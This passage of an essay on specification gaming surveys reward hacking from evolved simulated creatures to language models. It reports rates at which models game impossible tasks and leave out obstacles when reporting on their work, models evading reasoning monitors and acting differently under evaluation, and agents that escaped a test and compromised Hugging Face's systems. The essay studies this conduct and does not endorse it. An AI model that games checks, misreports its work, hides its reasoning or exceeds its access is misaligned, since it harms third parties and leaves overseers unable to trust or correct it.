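In a third case, researchers used a language model's judgements of progress to build a reward for agents learning to play NetHack. The agents also had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon, and one was credited with success in 40% of its games. When the researchers watched it play, they found that it stayed on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mould and ate it. This made the agent's character hallucinate, so nearby monsters changed appearance at every step. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the game's software recorded a success.

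Earlier agents had not found this trick. The researchers suspect that the better reward made the agent explore more thoroughly and so reach rarer parts of the game. The language model's knowledge of NetHack had improved the agent's exploration but had not fixed the test for success.

### Rates from developers and outside testers

Developers usually release a major model with a system card, a long document about its abilities and risks. Some cards include tests with impossible tasks, as ImpossibleBench does. *Reward Hacking*, a set of online notes, gives figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison.

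| Test | Instruction | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming tasks | No warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible programming tasks | Told not to game | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer screen | No warning | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible tasks using a computer screen | Told not to game | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less in all four conditions and responded more to the instruction. In the screen tasks, Opus 4.6 gamed more often after the warning, much as the models METR tested in 2025 did when asked to use only the intended methods.

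More recent cards suggest further improvement in some respects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) claims that the model, released in September, is much less likely than its recent predecessors to exceed the limits it has been given. Anthropic had also extended its tests to include longer tasks and a larger number of impossible ones. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

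These are developers' reports on their own products. Each developer chooses the tests, the wording of the instructions and the results to publish, so rates are hard to compare between companies' cards. Gray Swan, an AI security company, has tested models from several developers on the same 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives some of the results, including those for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page dates to 9 November 2026.

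| Model | Developer | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls the conclusions. It works with Nvidia on other tests, but Nvidia's models were among the worst for gaming the tests, so there is no sign that the partnership helped them.

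The rates in this table differ far too much for general ability to explain, which suggests that developers can do a great deal to reduce gaming, at least in scenarios like these. But GPT-6.2 Astra could game other tasks at a different rate from the 0.8% measured here. OpenAI's card reports that this model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that it was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Its low rate could reflect better training or more cautious behaviour in anything that looks like a test.

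METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, it might become more worried, since they could have learned to avoid detection. That reasoning is sound, but it makes low rates of misbehaviour hard to interpret. An evaluator needs further evidence, such as records of ordinary use, to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour.

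Rogero describes a study by Transluce, a research organisation, of real programming sessions with AI agents. Transluce looked for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% of the sessions as severe cases. This is much lower than the rates METR found on its hardest tasks, but most programming requests are presumably easier, and an agent that can do the work has less to gain from pretending.

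The difficulty of the tasks may also explain why studies disagree about whether more capable models game more. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On SpecBench, a 2026 test that uses long programming tasks, more capable models gamed less. Suppose two models each game half the tasks they can't solve honestly. On a test of 100 tasks, the weaker model can't solve 60 and so games 30, while the stronger one can't solve 20 and so games 10. The stronger model games a third as often, although both respond in the same way to a task they can't solve. On a harder test of 100 tasks, 60 of which it couldn't solve, the stronger model would also game 30.

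Outside evaluators are not entirely independent of the developers either. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post on Sol, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave it access to internal models. They had no right to approve the final text, but they could remove confidential details or withdraw without public notice. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor important to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

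### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, models that gamed a test caused damage outside it. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got out of the isolated environment and compromised parts of its own research systems and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

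Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out why. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers about 1,200 agents. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 700 agents took part in the attack and that, according to the investigators, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Greenblatt's summary of the report (2026) adds that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it.

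The agents' behaviour therefore still centred on the score, as the boat's did in the lagoon. But the boat could only affect a game, while these agents could reach the systems of a company that had no part in the test.

Rogero reports that OpenAI's models had been misusing one of the company's internal systems for more than two months before the attack, and that training continued after OpenAI discovered the misuse. He concludes that training reinforced the behaviour. This is plausible, but it depends on how much the misuse raised the models' scores.

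### What a model can report about its own gaming

Nothing in the circuits of Sims's creatures represented the walking he wanted. A language model, however, has learned from text about what people want from programs, tests and assistants. It can often describe the designer's aim correctly while doing something else, and many models also write out their reasoning before they act. These descriptions and written reasoning give observers evidence that Sims could not have had.

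Models are often open about gaming tests in this written reasoning. Rogero quotes reasoning from OpenAI models in training that includes the words "Let's hack", and cites a 2026 study by Kunvar Thaman in which models gave an explicit rationale in 72% of gaming episodes. Thaman adds that the models often presented the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. This complicates METR's conclusion that models know users would object. A model may say so when asked directly, yet reason during the task as if the behaviour were acceptable. A correct answer afterwards shows that the model can recognise the designer's intention, but not that this knowledge influenced its choice.

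A model's written reasoning may also be incomplete. METR tested this in 2025 by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that it had used one. Elaborate gaming should therefore be easier to detect than a simple shortcut that needs no written steps. But this holds only if training does not reward models for hiding their reasons. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that models penalised for mentioning gaming in their reasoning could learn to keep gaming without mentioning it.

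After the Hugging Face attack, METR set out what outsiders would need in order to find the causes of such behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists access to the models, staff and complete records, as well as a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Investigators could also remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the gaming disappears. This would be expensive for a large model, but it would test an explanation without relying on the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

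## Why general intelligence is not needed

Sims's creatures gamed their test without any representation of what he wanted, so gaming can't depend on understanding the designer's intention.

Exploiting a misspecified reward requires only three conditions. Candidates must receive a score. The optimiser must be able to reach candidates that do not serve the true objective but outscore those it finds that do. It must also keep the high scorers. All three conditions can hold when the agents understand nothing, make no plans and have no wish to deceive.

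### Winning by crashing the opponent

Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin in which students' programs played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry, a neural network trained by an evolutionary algorithm, won many games by opening with a move on an extremely distant square. The opposing programs enlarged their copies of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

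A person who planned this trick would need to know how the other programs stored the board. The network received only the position of the pieces and had to output a large number. The optimiser needed no information about memory either, because it selected networks that won. But the trick depended on how the network's output represented moves. If the network could have chosen only squares near the existing pieces, selection could not have produced a move that crashed the opponent.

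Gaming a reward can require less ability than doing the intended task. In another case that Lehman and colleagues report, researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They changed the safe objects in every generation so that a network could not inherit the answer, but they always alternated food and poison. Some high-scoring networks had hardly any connections and ignored most of their inputs, including the ones that identified the object. They used their last reward to alternate between eating and not eating. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order.

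A third case looks much more like deception. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying computer programs cope with high mutation rates, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured its copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

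Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and the survivors could then copy themselves faster.

Lehman and colleagues compare slowing down only during the test to playing dead. Selection explains this behavior without any intention to deceive. The test deleted mutants that had become faster everywhere, and programs that were slow everywhere left fewer descendants. Programs that were slow only in the test survived it and still reproduced quickly outside it. Better behavior in a test than in use is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a plan to deceive.

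### Two metres or forty

The range of available designs can determine whether gaming wins. The following example uses invented numbers and does not come from any published study.

Suppose the best possible crawler moves at 0.5 metres per second, and a tower of height h metres scores h/20 metres per second by toppling, as in the earlier model of a falling rod. If the program limits height to 2 metres, no tower scores more than 0.1 metres per second, and a good crawler wins. If the program draws heights evenly from 0 to 40 metres, every tower above 10 metres beats the best possible crawler, and three-quarters of random towers are that tall. The score, the search and the creatures' lack of intelligence are the same in both cases, so the different result comes from the range of heights allowed.

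The range also determines whether a longer search helps. Suppose one random design in a thousand can crawl, with every speed from 0 to 0.5 equally likely, and the rest are towers. With the 2-metre limit, four in five crawlers are faster than any tower. The chance of finding one of these faster crawlers is about 8% in a search of 100 designs and 55% in a search of 1,000. A search of 10,000 is almost certain to find one, so more optimisation pressure makes a good result more likely.

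If designs can be up to 40 metres tall, even a search of ten will almost certainly find a tower that beats every possible crawler, and a longer search will only find taller towers.

Ha's limit on his walkers' body dimensions works the same way as the 2-metre limit. But a designer has to know which dimension to restrict, since limiting the towers' width would have achieved nothing. That choice is harder in a neural network, which has thousands of adjustable numbers, few of them with an obvious meaning.

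### What greater capability changes

A more capable agent can produce a wider range of behaviour, which has much the same effect as raising the height limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could do so because they were good at finding security holes. A weaker agent with the same score and test would have had fewer ways to cheat. Some of the additional exploits will be ones the designer can't foresee, or can't recognise when they happen.

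A more capable agent can also find better solutions that do what its designers intended. Dharna and colleagues describe the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game was of a kind that players learn to make only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. The surprise was welcome because AlphaGo's score measured winning, which was what its designers wanted.

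Dharna and colleagues argue that the same kind of optimisation produces both discoveries like this and exploits. They add, again on anecdotal evidence, that large models trained on internet data can "supercharge" old ways of failing.

A capable system may also be able to work out what its designer meant. A household robot's owner might give it 10 points if the room looks tidy and deduct a point for every ten minutes of work. Putting everything in its place takes an hour and scores 4, while stuffing everything under the bed takes five minutes and scores 9.5. A robot that understands people can tell that the owner wants to find her things again, but it can also predict that she won't look under the bed. Training with this score would favour the robot that hides things.

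If the owner checks under the bed and gives no reward for hidden objects, the same understanding of people helps the robot with the real task. It can work out where she would expect to find a mug without trying every cupboard. Understanding people can therefore reduce gaming or make it worse, depending partly on what training rewards.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks lowered the true reward with only some of the proxies. Telling language models not to cheat worked much better in some tests than in others. Sims could not have told his creatures not to cheat, because they had no way to understand instructions.

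### Are these just programming errors?

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, argues in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) that artificial intelligence is like any other technology, in that engineers develop it gradually, test it before use and keep adjusting it to make it safer. On this view, the falling creatures were an ordinary fault that Sims found by testing and then fixed.

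Some cases are ordinary software bugs. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design a system for stopping aircraft as they landed on a ship. It found nearly perfect solutions almost at once. According to Lehman and colleagues, these solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero. Correcting the arithmetic would remove the bug.

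Other faults return in a new form after a repair. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the score. The search put all the atoms in the same place. The physicists changed the model to forbid this, and the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. Ofria's first repair also left a loophole. His final repair worked because it monitored how fast programs copied themselves in the main environment, which was much closer to what he wanted to control than their speed in a test.

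These mistakes can seem careless once explained. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event has happened, how predictable it was.

Many misspecified rewards are coded without error. Sims's program, for example, measured speed correctly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* attributes many faulty rewards to people confusing what they want with how they believe they can get it. A program can implement such a reward perfectly, so ordinary debugging won't find anything wrong.

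Testing has limits too. In a debate with Steven Pinker on the Future of Life Institute's podcast (*Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, 2020), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that billions of test calculations had failed to reveal a fault in the arithmetic of Intel's Pentium chip. Arithmetic has known right answers, but to test a powerful system's plans, engineers would have to predict their effects on the world and decide whether people would be happy with them.

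Russell also described an exchange with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook. LeCun had said that only someone extremely stupid would put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked about click-through, the practice of choosing content by how often users click on it. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using it years ago because it was the wrong objective.

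This is Russell's account of the conversation, and it partly supports both sides. Facebook did correct the objective, as Pinker would expect, but only after using it on a great many people. Patching works when someone notices a fault before it does much harm. Sims could catch faults early with ease because his creatures existed only in a simulation and took hours to evolve. It was harder for OpenAI in July 2026, when the fault had already affected another company before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

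### Would an intelligent system understand what we meant?

Pinker also argues that intelligence includes the ability to interpret someone's intentions in context, so a system clever enough to rewire human brains would know that people who asked to be happy did not mean for it to do that.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, makes a similar argument about an imaginary system that is told to maximise human happiness and puts everyone on a drip that produces pleasure. He reasons that a highly intelligent system would know that its conclusions can be wrong, because its concepts are imprecise and it has to cut its searches short. When its programmers protest that they never wanted the drip, it can continue only by treating its conclusion as beyond doubt, an assumption Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". This assumption contradicts what the system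 knows about itself, so he expects a coherent system to reject it and redesign itself to be safer.

*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online reply, says that this misreads Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the writers Loosemore criticises. Yudkowsky thinks the system would understand that its programmers considered the goal a mistake, but would carry on because nobody had given it the goal of doing what the programmers intended. He does not assume that it would be certain it was right or would ignore the protests.

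The reply depends on the difference between knowing a goal and having it. A system could correctly answer both "What did the programmers mean by happiness?" and "Which plan gets the highest happiness score?" but act only on the second answer. Similarly, many people know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but knowing this does not make them want more children, and they still use contraception.

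Pinker argues in Popular Science that being smart is not the same as wanting something, so an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone. By the same reasoning, it need not want to do what people intend.

In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker objected that a machine pursuing one goal regardless of everything else would be unintelligent by definition. He said even a car has brakes and a steering wheel as well as an engine. Russell replied that adding goals does not remove the problem, because any list of goals still amounts to a single ranking of possible futures, and the list will leave something out. For example, nobody would think to include the colour of the sky, but many people would be upset if it turned orange with pink stripes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model how far an optimiser can push whatever the list omits.

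A designer could try to get round this by making the system check its plans with people. Yudkowsky has objected that a system whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might alter their brains until they were satisfied. Loosemore asks why a system that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting would alter their brains without consulting them. This is a good answer if the system has to follow a fixed rule to ask before acting, but it is weaker if approval is part of the score, since the optimiser will then select whatever obtains approval most easily. For example, OpenAI's robot hand won approval by moving in front of an object it hadn't grasped.

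*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates a similar problem with an imaginary machine that resets time when the future scores badly. Users can press a button if they regret their wish, and the machine gives an enormous negative score to any future in which someone presses it. In the story, a burning beam kills the user as he reaches for the button. Because the button stays unpressed, this future scores very highly. The machine needs no understanding or ill will to produce this outcome, since it only rejects low-scoring futures. The story shows how selection can produce such failures but doesn't indicate how likely they are in practice.

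A reader who replied to Loosemore online argued that the stranger scenarios are only illustrations. Designers could probably guard against any one of them, but it is difficult to list every possible failure in advance.

Loosemore's argument is more convincing for systems that do not keep their goals separate from their knowledge. His main target is a logical machine with explicit goal statements. He contrasts it with systems, including human brains, whose behavior is determined by many weak constraints acting together rather than by any single statement. Language models are more like the second kind, because they interpret instructions with the same network that holds their knowledge. They are unlikely to misread an instruction as badly as the robot in Pinker's joke, which is told to "grab the waiter" and lifts him over its head.

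Some models have gamed their tests even though they could describe what the user intended. Pinker and Loosemore therefore seem right that capable systems will usually understand what people mean, but wrong to infer that these systems will act on it. The falling creatures are not evidence for either side, because they had no understanding of what their designers wanted.

### Does training for reward produce an agent that wants reward?

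In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning will not usually produce agents whose main goal is reward. He disputes an assumption in some arguments about advanced AI that a system trained to get reward will want it. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

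His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly according to the results of its actions. Suppose a policy goes left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number. If it goes left and receives reward R, one simple rule increases θ by

αR(1 − p),

where α is the step size. Let α = 1 and start with θ = 0, so the policy goes left half the time. A reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of going left to 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised them to 1 and 73%. The reward determines how much the policy changes. The policy itself does not need to receive the reward as an input or represent it in any way.

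Turner imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because training strengthened collecting rubbish rather than thinking about the button.

Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, so it does not particularly favour agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people do not make that their aim.

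Selecting Sims's creatures for speed produced bodies that fell over, and no creature needed to want speed or represent it. The creatures are therefore poor evidence that a trained system will want its reward.

Turner's conclusion has several limits. Some algorithms choose actions by estimating the value of every situation, and under certain conditions they are guaranteed to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner argues that these conditions do not hold for real agents, which can't safely try everything. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about his essay, records the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

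Turner also says he had not analysed language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning begins. He accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that an agent already has, and a language model may have read a great deal about rewards and graders before that training starts.

A large model appeared to seek reward in Anthropic's 2026 experiment, which suggests that training can produce a reward-seeking model. Anthropic deliberately trained it on exploitable tasks, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

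Even if Turner is right, agents can still game a score. The boat in CoastRunners could learn to drive in circles without wanting points, because the points strengthened that behaviour. Turner advises researchers to stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and to consider what kind of thinking each reward will strengthen. They would still have to choose rewards carefully, since a faulty reward can strengthen the wrong behaviour.

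### How far the comparison goes

The creatures' case shows that a system trained on a faulty score can game it without any hostile intention, so a lack of hostile intention is not enough to make an advanced system safe. Greater intelligence doesn't remove the three conditions for gaming, although it may help if training also rewards acting on what people mean.

When Sims changed the start of his test, tall creatures lost their advantage and other kinds evolved. No creature tried to prevent the change, so the case provides no evidence that an advanced system would resist correction.

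The argument that advanced systems would resist human control concerns agents that plan. In the Future of Life Institute debate, Russell cited the researcher Steve Omohundro and said that a powerful optimiser would try to acquire computing power and other resources, because these help with any objective people give it. Pinker denied that a complex system must try to preserve itself. A phone does not resist being dropped in a toilet, and a bee dies when it stings to protect its colony. The simulated creatures did not plan, so they are not evidence for either side.

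They are also a poor guide to how much harm a failure could do. Russell does not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity. He expects early warnings, and expects people to respond by solving the problem or restricting further development. But he thinks they can do so only if they discuss possible failures openly, as nuclear engineers do. Pinker worries that too much attention to remote dangers will divert talented people from problems such as climate change.

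Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, which he expects would make them more willing to defer to people. Such a machine would treat a score for speed as a clue to what Sims wanted, and might ask him whether falling over counted. To do this, the machine would need to represent another person's aims, which is not necessary for gaming a score. Russell acknowledges that this approach could also fail, because people's preferences can change and a machine might influence them in ways that make its task easier.
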